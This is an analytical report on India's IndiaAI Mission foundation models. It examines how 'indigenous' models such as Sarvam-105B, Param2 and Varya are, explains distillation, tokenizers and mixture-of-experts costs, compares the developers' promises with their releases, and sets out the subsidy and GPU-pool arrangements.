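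1. **Fully indigenous.** An Indian organisation trains the model from scratch on computers that are in India or under Indian control. A significant share of the data comes from Indian sources.
2. **India-led, with global components.** An Indian organisation develops the model but may use foreign cloud computing, foreign training software or a mixture of global and Indian data.
3. **India-adapted.** An Indian organisation fine-tunes or otherwise adapts a foreign base model for Indian languages or uses.

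Agarwal and Jain admit that "India-controlled compute" and "significant share" are qualitative terms. Making them precise would require training details that developers don't always publish.

The tiers also overlap. A dataset with a significant share of Indian material is usually a mixture of global and Indian data, so the same model could count as fully indigenous or India-led. The computers may be either in India or under Indian control, so a model trained in an American company's data centre in Mumbai could count as fully indigenous. The definition sets no conditions on chips, the developer's shareholders or the licence, so a fully indigenous model could run on foreign chips, come from a developer owned mostly by foreign investors and be closed to everyone but that developer.

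Still, the tiers distinguish training a model from adapting one, the two cases that the white paper's terms most often blur. Agarwal and Jain could place only three of the mission's twelve developers, with Sarvam AI and BharatGen in the top tier and Avataar in the lowest. They found too little public documentation to place the other nine. Some of those nine have not released a model yet, but the government already describes their work as indigenous.

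### The models trained from scratch

Sarvam-105B has the strongest claim to be fully indigenous. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes both models as trained from scratch, entirely in India, on computers provided under the IndiaAI Mission. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis gives the same account in *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). According to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026), the Indian company Yotta ran the data centre, and Nvidia provided the chips and technical support.

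The evidence about data is weaker. Agarwal and Jain count the requirement as met because Sarvam used "internally curated datasets", but selecting the material internally doesn't establish how much of it came from India. Pratyush Kumar, Sarvam's chief executive, went further at the launch, saying that everything had been built "from scratch, with no data dependency", as Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026) reported. Yet Sarvam pretrained the smaller model on 16 trillion tokens, far more text than any company could write. Nvidia, in its account of the work, mentions mixed Hindi and English text scraped from the web. Kumar's remark makes sense only if he meant that Sarvam assembled its own collection instead of using one that another developer had prepared.

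Agarwal and Jain provisionally class BharatGen's Param2 as fully indigenous. BharatGen's links to AIRAWAT, a national computing system, satisfy one part of the definition, but Agarwal and Jain have not verified that BharatGen trained the model from scratch or that enough of its data came from India. BharatGen could provide the missing evidence by publishing the details.

### Sarvam-M

Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam-M, came out in May 2025. The company openly named the model after Mistral, the French developer of its base model. That base model was Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Base-2503, according to Nvidia's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025). The government's own repository, AIKosh, also lists Sarvam-M as built on Mistral-Small in *sarvamM*. Agarwal and Jain don't classify Sarvam-M, but it clearly fits their definition of an India-adapted model.

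Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes in unusual detail how the company adapted the model. Sarvam collected 11.5 million prompts (questions and instructions for a model) from public datasets and kept 3.7 million, all in English, after removing duplicates and poor examples. It then translated about a third of them into ten Indian languages, using models built on Llama, from the American company Meta. Half of these translations were in the native script. The rest either mixed in English or used Roman letters, as many Indians do when they type.

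Each prompt also needed a good answer for the model to learn from. Sarvam compared answers from three foreign models and found that DeepSeek R1, from China, wrote the best ones in formal Indian languages. It scored the answers with a Llama model that it had trained on judgements by Google's Gemini.

Some of the answers showed signs of their Chinese origin. One prompt asked what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 American midterm elections and redrawn the electoral districts in their favour. The answer praised the Chinese government's policy of not interfering in other countries' affairs. Sarvam used another Llama model to search for political, national and cultural bias. It flagged about 0.5% of the answers, or about 18,500 if that share applies to all 3.7 million. Sarvam had the flagged answers rewritten, partly with a version of DeepSeek R1 that the American company Perplexity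 had altered to reduce its bias. Sarvam also rewrote about 5% of the answers to suit Indian life.

Before Sarvam adapted it, the Mistral model lacked a basic grasp of whole numbers in Hindi. Sarvam reports that the adaptation raised the model's score on school mathematics problems in Indian languages written in Roman letters from 44% to 82%, while its score on an English general knowledge test fell by about one percentage point. These results support the case for adaptation, since Sarvam greatly improved the model's fit to India without paying for pretraining.

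A developer's nationality can reveal little about where a model's components came from. Sarvam's Indian team chose the languages, tasks and tone, but it started from the parameters of a French model, used answers from Chinese models, and relied on American software for translation and checking. Sarvam published the model as a step towards a "sovereign AI ecosystem", which fairly describes the company's direction but not the model's components.

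### Varya and distillation

S. Krishnan of MeitY launched Avataar's Varya in New Delhi on 12 June 2026, the day of the American order against Anthropic's models. The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026) called Varya the country's first video foundational model. Krishnan presented it as an answer to those who say model making can't succeed in India, and said it showed that "India won't be second to anybody in an effort of this nature".

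Varya is distilled from Wan 2.2, an open-weight video model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The Pioneer didn't mention this. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *Video Story Generating Indigenous AI Model Varya launched* (2026), described Varya as both indigenous and distilled but didn't name the model it came from.

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. A language model shows the idea most simply. Ordinary training text gives only the word that actually came next. A teacher gives a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 90% for "Bengaluru", 6% for "Mysuru" and tiny amounts for the rest. The training program adjusts the student to reduce the gap between the two sets of probabilities, often measured as

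Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

where *p* is the teacher's probability for each word *x* and *q* is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly. Because each example carries more information than a single correct word, the student can learn from fewer of them. A simpler method is to train the student on the teacher's finished answers, as Sarvam did with DeepSeek's.

Video models such as Wan start from random noise and remove it in steps until a clip appears. Varya takes four steps, compared with 50 for its teacher, Wan 2.2. Fewer steps mean less computing, and The Next Web reports that Varya generates video ten times faster, at a cost of about half a rupee per second of video.

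Varya is probably no smaller than the Wan 2.2 model it was distilled from, although distillation often produces a smaller model. It has 14 billion parameters, according to Outlook Business' *Avataar has unveiled Varya, a 14-billion-parameter distilled video AI model*, and the main published versions of Wan 2.2 are in the same class, according to PyPI's *Wan*. The saving seems to come from generating video in fewer steps. Developers other than Avataar have also distilled Wan models to make them faster.

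Avataar trained Varya on selected data so that the model would show Indian clothing, food, buildings and festivals correctly, and it used subsidised national computers for the research, according to *India AI Mission launches indigenous Varya to make frontier video AI affordable*. Agarwal and Jain place Varya in their lowest tier, India-adapted. A cheap video model that shows a Tamil wedding correctly is useful, but Varya is weak evidence for Krishnan's claim about model making because Alibaba had already done the most expensive part.

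### What the mission's call asked for

Avataar was within the rules of the IndiaAI Mission's call for proposals, issued on 30 January 2025, whose only test of origin concerns data. Models "must be trained on Indian datasets", according to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The text of the call, as the newspaper Janmabhumi printed it, uses the weaker "should". Neither document gives a minimum share of Indian data or explains whether a translation of an English dataset counts as Indian.

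The call for proposals aimed to support Indian researchers, startups and entrepreneurs, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, but it set no limit on foreign shareholders and didn't require applicants to train models from scratch. Abhishek Singh, the official in charge of IndiaAI, told applicants at a question session that they could build on an existing open-source model if they convinced the mission's experts (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*). Applicants couldn't have met a requirement to use Indian chips, since all the processors on offer came from American companies.

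The call is clearer about rights. The developer keeps the intellectual property but must give the government a perpetual licence to use the model for public purposes. This licence does more for sovereignty than the word "indigenous", because the government could keep using a model after its developer had lost interest or changed owners. The government would still need its own copy of the parameters, and the staff and machines to run the model. The licence also gives rights only to the government, so a hospital or a small firm needs the developer to publish the model.

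The mission's flexible approach is defensible. Requiring every team to train from scratch would have forced some to spend public money repeating work that Alibaba or Mistral gives away. The problem is how officials describe the results. A December 2025 note from the government's Press Information Bureau says that this part of the mission develops "India's own" models and ensures "sovereign capability", though the mission's rules would admit a foreign model with some Indian training on top.

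### Which parts matter for which aim

Good service in Indian languages depends mostly on the data and the later stages of training. Sarvam-M was built from a French model's parameters and improved greatly on them, and the make of the chips did not affect whether it understood Odia. A test for this aim should measure the model's abilities rather than its origin.

To guard against a foreign cutoff, a user needs a copy of the parameters, a licence that the owner can't revoke and computers in India. Mistral released the model that Sarvam-M is built on under Apache 2.0, which irrevocably permits copying and modification, so a downloaded copy of Sarvam-M is about as safe from an American or French order as one of Sarvam-105B. Users without a copy can lose access even when the supplier is Indian. Sarvam has since withdrawn Sarvam-M from its online service and told customers to move to Sarvam-105B,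 according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M (Deprecated)*.

Training from scratch protects India's present models from a foreign cutoff better than its future ones, because developers still depend on imported chips. If the United States stopped selling these chips to India, Sarvam-105B would keep running on the machines already there, but its developer would struggle to train a much larger successor or replace worn-out equipment.

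Control over bias depends mainly on the parameters and the data. Sarvam could search its own training answers for Chinese government views, but it couldn't examine the data Mistral had used to pretrain the base model. An adapted model may therefore keep working after a cutoff but still carry the biases of the base model's developer. A developer that trains from scratch can in principle trace a bias to its source, unless it trains on answers from foreign models, which could reintroduce similar biases.

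If the aim is to build an Indian industry, training from scratch matters more, because a team that only adapts models doesn't learn to pretrain them. But adaptation can be a useful start. Sarvam launched its first large model trained from scratch about nine months after releasing Sarvam-M, an adapted model.

A single label can't serve all these purposes. A state tourism office that uses Varya for short films has little reason to worry about Alibaba's part in it. But a defence department that refuses Chinese models would want to know about Alibaba's part, and could not have learned of it from the word "indigenous" in the launch announcement.

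## Large, small and multimodal models in the plan

A model's size affects what it costs to run and whether it fits on a phone. In Jain and Thakur's layered plan, large language models form the base, and developers build small ones on top for single sectors or government departments.

The White Paper on Indigenous Foundation Models predicts that small models will do local tasks accurately with less data and energy, and will run at the "edge", on a phone or a clinic's own computer. It also calls for small models that handle speech and images, and describes voice assistants as central to including people and delivering public services.

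### Getting a small model from a large one

The paper doesn't explain how developers would derive a small model from a large one. Fine-tuning alone can't shrink a model, because it changes the values of the parameters but not their number. Sarvam-105B would need as much memory after fine-tuning on crop diseases as before. A developer who wants a model of 2 billion parameters has to train it separately, using the large model for distillation or to generate training examples.

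Another method keeps the large model and adds an adapter for each use. Most of a language model consists of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Sarvam-105B represents each token internally as a list of 4,096 numbers, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, so a square matrix that transforms such a list has about 16.8 million entries. In the most common kind of adapter, the developer freezes this matrix, *W*, and learns only a correction:

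W + BA.

If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, storing the correction takes 131,072 entries, less than 1% as many as the original. Twenty departments could share one copy of the base model and each keep a small adapter. This fits the idea of layers, but the base model still needs a data centre, so this approach doesn't let it run on a phone.

In practice, Indian developers have mostly built small models from other small models. BharatGen made AgriParam, for farming, and FinanceParam by fine-tuning a version of the 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1, according to the model list accompanying BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026). It has also released AyurParam, a model of about 3 billion parameters for Ayurvedic medicine. Developers evidently don't need to wait for the plan's large models before building small ones.

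Tuning a model for a subject also improves its language skills less than the plan assumes. When Tech Mahindra adapted an Nvidia model for school subjects, fine-tuning improved its formulas, calculations and step-by-step solutions. But Tech Mahindra's *Hybrid AI Architectures for Multilingual Education* reports that the model's quality still varied across Indian languages, and was better in Hindi and other languages written in Devanagari than in those with less training text. A health or farming model tuned from a base that is weak in Santali will probably be weak in Santali too.

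A small model can specialise in a language instead of a sector. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, with Tamil making up 58% of its pretraining tokens. Its developers searched in October 2026 and found no larger public model of this kind for Tamil. The white paper organises its layers by sector and department, but a Tamil-speaking farmer might gain more from a model like this than from a farming model that works mainly in Hindi and English.

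### Mixture of experts

The argument for small models is that they cost less, but a model's total size doesn't reliably indicate its cost. Because Sarvam-105B is a mixture of experts, it uses only 10.3 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token.

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. Sarvam-105B has layers that contain 128 separate small networks, called experts. For each token, another small network, the router, computes a score for every expert. The model then runs the eight experts with the highest scores, together with one shared expert that processes every token, and adds up the results:

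y = E_shared(x) + Σ g_i(x) E_i(x).

Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert *i*, g_i(x) is a weight based on that expert's score, and the sum runs over the eight chosen experts. The router and the experts learn together during training which tokens each expert should handle, without anyone assigning subjects or languages to the experts.

The model uses only eight of its 128 experts, about 6%, for each token, but it uses nearly 10% of its parameters because some parts work on every token. These include the shared expert and the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

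Training such a model can go wrong if the router sends most tokens to a few experts and the others learn little. Sarvam AI reduced this risk by scoring each expert separately, instead of making the scores add up to a fixed total, and by adding a correction that evens out how often each expert is used.

The table compares how much memory and computation the models need. The estimates are based on two bytes of memory per parameter and two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter used. They exclude the extra memory and computation that long texts require.

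| Model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Memory | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 105 billion | 105 billion | 105 billion | 210 GB | 210 billion |
| Sarvam-105B | 106 billion | 10.3 billion | 212 GB | 21 billion |
| Sarvam-30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 GB | 5 billion |
| Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | 34 GB | 5 billion |
| Dense model, 2 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion | 4 GB | 4 billion |

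Sarvam-105B uses about a tenth as much computation per token as a dense model of its size, but it needs just as much memory because the next token may use different experts. Compared with the 2-billion-parameter model, it uses five times the computation and needs 53 times the memory.

The published file sizes are consistent with this arithmetic. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B* is a 59.92 GB download. If a gigabyte on AIKosh means 2³⁰ bytes, as it does on many computers, that is 64.3 billion bytes, or about two bytes for each of 32 billion parameters.

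Developers can also store each parameter less precisely. Sarvam AI offers a version of the 105B model with one byte per parameter, which halves the memory to about 106 GB, and its sample instructions split the model between two GPUs. The company also runs Sarvam-30B on a MacBook Pro at roughly half a byte per parameter, or about 16 GB. That would be hard to fit on a phone, but a 2-billion-parameter model stored the same way takes about 1 GB.

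These figures support the small models most strongly where memory is the main constraint, as on phones, in remote clinics and on a single department's server. The case is weaker in a busy data centre, where many users share one copy of the large model. Sharing makes the memory needed per question small, so the difference in computation matters more. Five times the computation may be justified for a model that can handle an unexpected question. Sarvam-30B narrows the gap further, since it uses about as much computation per token as a small model.

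The same design reduces the compute needed for training. A common estimate is that pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. By this estimate, training on 12 trillion tokens would have needed about 7.4 × 10²³ operations for Sarvam-105B, and about ten times as many for a dense model of 105 billion parameters.

### How a tokenizer raises the price of an Indian language

The costs above are per token, and the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the tokenizer. To build most tokenizers, a program starts with single characters or bytes, then repeatedly joins the pair of pieces that most often occur side by side in a sample of text into a new piece, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while words in Indian languages stay split into several tokens.

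Odia is an extreme case. In the standard encoding, each Odia character takes three bytes, so a six-character word can become 18 tokens if the tokenizer has learned no Odia pieces. In *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model*, Pundalik, Sawarkar and colleagues (2025) measured 17.23 tokens per Odia word for the tokenizer of Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from a French model. BharatGen's tokenizer, designed for Indian languages, used 1.75. In English, BharatGen's tokenizer used slightly more tokens per word than Sarvam-M's, 1.51 compared with 1.37.

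Comparing token counts across languages can exaggerate the disadvantage, because one Malayalam word often expresses what takes several words in English. Comparing two tokenizers on the same language avoids this problem. The Bengaluru company Gnani AI did this for Evon v3.3, its version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano with a larger vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.97 tokens per Malayalam word with the original tokenizer and 2.77 with the new one.

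Suppose a ministry wants the model to read a circular of 1,000 Malayalam words. The original tokenizer turns it into about 4,970 tokens and the new one into about 2,770. Evon uses 3.31 billion parameters per token, so the computation falls from about 33 trillion operations to 18 trillion. If a supplier charges by the token, the bill falls by 44%. A model with Param2's limit of 4,096 tokens could take in the whole circular only at the new tokenizer's rate.

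Gnani kept Nvidia's 131,072 tokens and added 32,000 more by continuing the joining process on text in eight Indian languages. Replacing the tokenizer would have broken the connection between each token and what the model had learned about it.

Each new token needs a row of numbers in the table the model uses to read tokens, and another in the table it uses to write them. Random numbers would be a bad start. Gnani instead took the average of the rows for the old pieces that used to spell the new token:

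e_new(t) = (1/|S(t)|) Σ e_old(s),

where S(t) is the set of old pieces that make up token *t*, and the sum runs over those pieces. The two tables together gained 32,000 × 2,688 × 2, or about 172 million, parameters.

Gnani then trained only the new rows, on about 3 billion tokens, nine-tenths of them from Indian languages. In the first attempt, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, also shrank the old rows, which were supposed to be frozen. After 8,000 steps they had moved by about 4%, enough to bring the model's results on an English test close to chance. Gnani fixed this by restoring the old rows after every step. After training the new rows, it continued pretraining the whole model on English and Indian-language text.

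Across the eight languages, the average fell 38.6%, from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18. Gujarati improved the most and Hindi the least. Gnani did not design the extension for Odia or Punjabi. The new vocabulary also helps much less when people write Indian languages in Roman letters, as many do on phones. Tamil takes 2.31 tokens per word in its own script and 5.96 in Roman letters.

A model with a better tokenizer can still answer in the wrong language. In the last stage of training, Gnani rewarded Evon for correct answers but not for keeping to the language of the question. On one Indian-language reading test, the released model answered most questions in English. Raj and colleagues tested a fix that also rewards answering in the right language, but Gnani has not released that version.

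### The main language models

Sarvam AI trained its two models from scratch, so it could design a tokenizer for all 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution and their 12 scripts. It gave a "substantial portion" of the training budget to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but did not give the other twelve scheduled languages the same priority. The rest of the data includes code, mathematics, specialised knowledge and general web text, with synthetic material in every category.

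Sarvam trained the larger model on less text than the smaller one, 12 trillion tokens against 16 trillion. After pretraining, Sarvam fine-tuned both on selected prompts, including examples of dangerous requests specific to India. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Sarvam removed tasks that the models always or never solved, since neither kind helps them improve.

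Sarvam-30B runs the company's conversational agents, where speed matters, and Sarvam-105B runs its assistant, Indus. According to Artificial Analysis, the smaller model accepts up to 65,000 tokens at a time and the larger one 128,000. Both handle only text. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use them commercially.

BharatGen started much smaller, with Param-1, a dense model of 2.9 billion parameters for Hindi and English. Pundalik and colleagues report that the first phase of training used 5 trillion tokens, including 1.52 trillion Hindi tokens from scanned books, translations and the web. They describe this as a 25% share for Indian languages, though it works out at 30%, all of it Hindi. The developers removed documents with a lot of code or mathematics to concentrate on ordinary language. A second phase used 2 trillion tokens of more factual text, half in Hindi and half in English.

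Pundalik and colleagues trained Param-1 with an Nvidia Nemotron tokenizer, although their report presents BharatGen's own tokenizer as one of the model's main features. They acknowledge this at the end of their tokenizer comparison. The two Nemotron tokenizers they measured need 1.77 and 1.97 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 1.43 for BharatGen's. Param-1 therefore probably uses at least 24% more tokens per Hindi word than it would with BharatGen's tokenizer, which its developers recommend.

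Param2, which BharatGen launched in February 2026, covers English and all 22 scheduled languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 experts, and BharatGen trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. Its limit of 4,096 tokens is tight because the question, any attached document and the reasoning the model writes before it answers all have to fit.

AIKosh lists BharatGen's *Param 1 Indic-Scale Bilingual Foundation Model* (2025) under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. BharatGen released the far more capable Param2 under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Jain and Thakur expect startups to build on the mission's models through AIKosh, but a startup would need separate permission to sell a service based on Param2.

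### Models for people who do not type

Developers can let people speak to a text model by connecting it to two speech models. A speech recogniser turns the question into text, the language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Each step adds a delay, and a word the recogniser gets wrong can make the answer wrong.

BharatGen has released a model for each step. Its recogniser, Shrutam-2, uses a speech encoder to turn sound into lists of numbers. A connecting layer, itself a mixture of experts, converts these into a form that a pretrained language model can process to produce the transcript. Shrutam-2 covers 12 Indian languages, has a file size of 8.37 GB and carries a non-commercial licence. BharatGen's model for the last step, Sooktam-2, generates speech in 12 languages, including Indian English.

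Param2 generates text in 22 Indian languages, but BharatGen's chain has no speech recognition for at least ten of them. Speakers of those languages who can't read or type, the people a voice service is supposed to reach, would not benefit from Param2's wider coverage.

Gnani is trying to avoid converting speech to text. Jain and Thakur describe its Inya VoiceOS, launched in February 2026, as a voice-to-voice model that processes sound directly in more than 15 languages, which reduces delay.

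A language model can take in images much as it takes in speech, through an encoder that turns parts of a picture into lists of numbers. BharatGen's Patram does this for scanned documents in Indian formats. Avataar's Varya, adapted from a Chinese model, produces video.

The annex describes BharatGen's project as multimodal, but BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, said in February that the group had "chosen to build single-modality multilingual models" (Padmanabhan, 2026, *Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI*). Separate models are easier to replace one at a time, but running them in a chain still causes delays and errors. The article's headline quotes Bal's remark that most uses don't need a trillion parameters, yet the annex promises models of up to that size from BharatGen. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take 2,000 GB of memory.

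### What the developers promised and released

In July 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw told Parliament that the mission had identified 20 proposals for support, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The proposals come from the twelve developers in the white paper's annex. The table compares what the annex lists for each developer with what had been released by early December.

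| Developer | Promised in the annex | Released by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Language models of 105 billion and 30 billion parameters | Both |
| Soket AI | Open-source multilingual text model, 120 billion | EKA-1 (November) |
| Gnani AI | Multilingual real-time speech model, 14 billion | Inya VoiceOS and Vachana, for voice (February); Evon, a text model of about 30 billion |
| Gan AI | Text-to-speech model, 70 billion | Nothing under its own name; possibly Chariot-1 (November) |
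| Avataar AI | "AI avatars" for farming, health and governance, up to 70 billion | Varya, a video model of 14 billion (June) |
| BharatGen | Multilingual and multimodal models, 2 billion to 1 trillion | Param-1 (2.9 billion), Param2 (17 billion), and separate speech and document models |
| Fractal Analytics | Reasoning model for science and medicine, up to 70 billion | Vaidya 2.0, for medical reasoning (February); more in development |
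| Tech Mahindra | Model for Hindi dialects, 8 billion, and Orion, a platform for AI agents | Project Indus, 8 billion (February), and Orion; more in development |
| Zenteiq | BrahmAI, a multimodal science model, 8 to 80 billion | Dhīr 2B and 5B (November) |
| GenLoop | Three small models of 2 billion for all 22 scheduled languages | None reported |
| Intellihealth | Model for brain signals, 20 billion | None reported |
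| Shodh AI | Model for discovering materials, 7 billion | Early version of Project Skanda (February); LUCAN 3B and 10B |

Only Sarvam has clearly delivered the large models it promised. Several others have released a different kind of model from the one they promised. Gnani promised a speech model, but its largest release is a text model, and Avataar promised avatars but released a video generator. Releasing a smaller model than promised isn't necessarily a failure, since a 5-billion-parameter model that works offline may serve a district office better than an unfinished 80-billion-parameter one. But the mission can't treat the smaller models as proof that the larger ones are coming.

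GenLoop's absence matters more to the layered plan than its size suggests, because its three models, including a filter for harmful content, would have been the clearest example of small models for all 22 languages.

The official list of releases also leaves out some models. On 9 November, Business Standard named Gnani and Shodh AI among the companies still working on their models, but AIKosh already offers models from both. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products* counts Gnani's voice system Vachana among the mission's first launches. Officials may be counting only models that complete an approved project.

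Shodh AI's releases show how loosely the term "foundation model" can be used. In February, the company announced with Nvidia an early version of Project Skanda, its model for materials, according to a press release in ThePrint's *Shodh AI Launches India’s First Generative AI Model for Material Science* (2026). A later press release, Business Standard's *Shodh AI Creates LUCAN, a Physical AI Model* (2026), introduced LUCAN, which is meant to help take a molecule or biological process into reliable factory production. LUCAN 3B processes numerical data from reactors, and Shodh AI supplies it with adapters for two types of reactor. This is close to the white paper's idea of one base model with specialised additions, although LUCAN's base is small and is not conversational.

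On 4 November news agencies reported two releases from the mission, Soket's EKA-1 and Zenteiq's Dhīr. Webindia123's *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (2026) reported them a day earlier as three models, because Dhīr comes in two sizes. According to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026), EKA-1 covers English and all 22 scheduled languages and is meant for mathematics, code, reasoning and agents. Soket's chief executive said it was tailored to banking, financial services and cybersecurity. It is sparse, meaning it uses only part of its parameters for each token. IANS doesn't give its size, so it is unclear from the report whether Soket has reached the promised 120 billion parameters.

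Dhīr answers questions from a user's own documents without an internet connection, and its developers intend it for defence, government, industry and schools. It can run on a phone, so the documents don't have to leave the device. At half a byte per parameter, the two versions would take about 1 GB and 2.5 GB. Of the releases so far, Dhīr is closest to the small models that Jain and Thakur describe, though according to the annex, Zenteiq was to build a science model.

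Chariot-1 followed on 26 November. Its developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, does not appear in the annex, but it has probably taken over Gan AI's place in the mission. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) calls Chariot one of the first four teams selected. Those four were Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. Chariot can't have been selected under its present name, because the selection took place in 2025 and the company was founded in 2026, according to Faisal's *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (2026). Sarvam, Soket and Gnani have kept their names, and Chariot-1 includes the kind of text-to-speech model that Gan AI had promised. However, neither report mentions Gan AI, and officials still listed it separately on 9 November.

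Chariot-1 also addresses two problems in the layered plan. The first is that computers store corresponding letters in different Indian scripts, such as those for the sound *ka*, as separate characters. Chariot's IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to 350 shared letters, so a model can apply what it learns from a word in one script to related words in another. IANS reports that Indian text takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens with IndicShift than with OpenAI's GPT tokenizer.

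The second is the need for several sizes. Chariot trained versions with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters in a single run, and reports that this was 62% faster than training them separately. The largest is a mixture of experts that uses 4 billion parameters per token and is meant for data centres, while the smaller two are for laptops and phones. The language model and the speech synthesiser cover English and ten of the 22 Indian languages that the white paper's developers aim to serve.

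## Selecting developers and sharing computing power

Most of the models in that table began as proposals submitted in response to MeitY's January 2025 call. The IndiaAI Mission selects proposals, then pays for some or all of the computing each developer needs. The chips belong to private companies, which rent them out through a government portal.

### From 506 proposals to twelve teams

MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the release that launched the call, lists the criteria evaluators were to use: the team's expertise, technical approach and data, timetable, the model's likely uses, compliance with data protection law, plans to reduce bias, commercial prospects and budget. The release gives no weights for these criteria.

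MeitY took proposals continuously and planned to evaluate them in the order they arrived. This lets the ministry fund a strong team without waiting for a deadline, but it works less well as a competition because evaluators can't compare an early proposal with a better one that arrives two months later.

According to Sachdeva, applicants send a pitch or business plan of two or three pages, with their credentials, data strategy and expected expenses. A Project Management and Evaluation Committee then approves the amounts. For a large request, it may also want a detailed project report and a bill of materials, which lists the chips and services the team needs.

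By the end of April 2025, MeitY had received 506 proposals. It chose Sarvam AI on 26 April and announced Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI on 30 May in *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). In September it added the other eight teams, including BharatGen.

The evaluators had to ration GPUs as well as money. According to Sachdeva, 43 of the proposals were for large language models that would each need 2,000 or more GPUs. Running all 43 at once would have taken at least 86,000, more than twice as many as the mission had arranged by the end of that year.

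Sachdeva also worries that the process favours established startups and leading institutes over smaller applicants from outside the big cities. MeitY could settle the question by publishing where the 506 proposals came from. The list of winners alone is not enough to show bias, because strong institutions would also win a fair contest.

### Grants, computing credits and shares

The call offered grants and computing credits, with payments tied to milestones. The government could also invest further in return for shares if both sides agreed, and teams could raise money elsewhere.

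Accounts of how much the mission pays towards computing costs are hard to reconcile. Ordinary users of the GPU pool get a subsidy of up to 40%. In 2025 a person familiar with the scheme told Outlook Business that teams building foundation models get 100% (Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*). But in December 2025 Jain gave the support as "up to 25% of compute costs", with 40% of that support as grants and 60% as equity. The Press Information Bureau repeated the 25% figure in February 2026.

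*IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report copied to an online forum, puts the bill for Sarvam's chips at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, or 40%. But a government backgrounder, *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (Press Information Bureau, 2026), gives Sarvam's "financial and compute support" as ₹246.72 crore, which is the whole bill.

Nearly all of these figures would fit if the mission covers the entire computing bill, 40% as a subsidy and 60% in exchange for shares. The 25% could then be extra money for data and staff, which Sachdeva mentions as a separate allowance. On this reading, about ₹148 crore of Sarvam's support would be a state investment. This is an inference from the numbers, and MeitY could confirm or correct it by publishing the contract terms.

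Shares in Sarvam, unlike a grant, would return some of the public's money if the company succeeds. They would also give the government a financial interest in a company whose models it may buy, test and regulate. This conflict of interest would be greater if ministries had to choose Indian models, as officials suggested in November 2026.

According to Agarwal and Jain, a government disclosure of February 2026 lists the computing and other support for each of the twelve teams. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* reports support of ₹1,058.52 crore for BharatGen, ₹246.72 crore for Sarvam and ₹177.27 crore for Gnani. It calls Sarvam's allocation the largest, although BharatGen's is more than four times as big. BharatGen's support has grown since September 2025, when Entrepreneur reported it as ₹988.6 crore. Sachdeva reports support as low as ₹2.61 crore,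 about a four-hundredth of BharatGen's.

### How the GPU pool works

The pool is a price agreement between the government and private data centre companies. In August 2024 MeitY invited companies to offer AI computing. Nineteen applied, thirteen presented their plans to a technical committee, and ten qualified. MeitY opened their price bids on 22 January 2025.

The lowest bidder for each type of chip joined the scheme first. Other bidders could offer the same chip only if they matched its price. A user applies through the IndiaAI Compute Portal and pays the agreed price minus the subsidy. The agreements run for three years, with an optional fourth.

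The bids varied widely by chip and length of booking. The table gives the lowest hourly bids for some common chips and what a user would pay after the full 40% subsidy.

| Chip | Lowest bid, booked by the hour | After subsidy | Lowest bid, booked for a year | After subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | ₹50 | ₹30 | ₹25 | ₹15 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | ₹64 | ₹38 | ₹38 | ₹23 |
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | ₹151 | ₹91 | ₹90 | ₹54 |
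| AMD MI325X | ₹188 | ₹113 | ₹95 | ₹57 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | ₹140 | ₹84 | ₹100 | ₹60 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | ₹170 | ₹102 | ₹130 | ₹78 |

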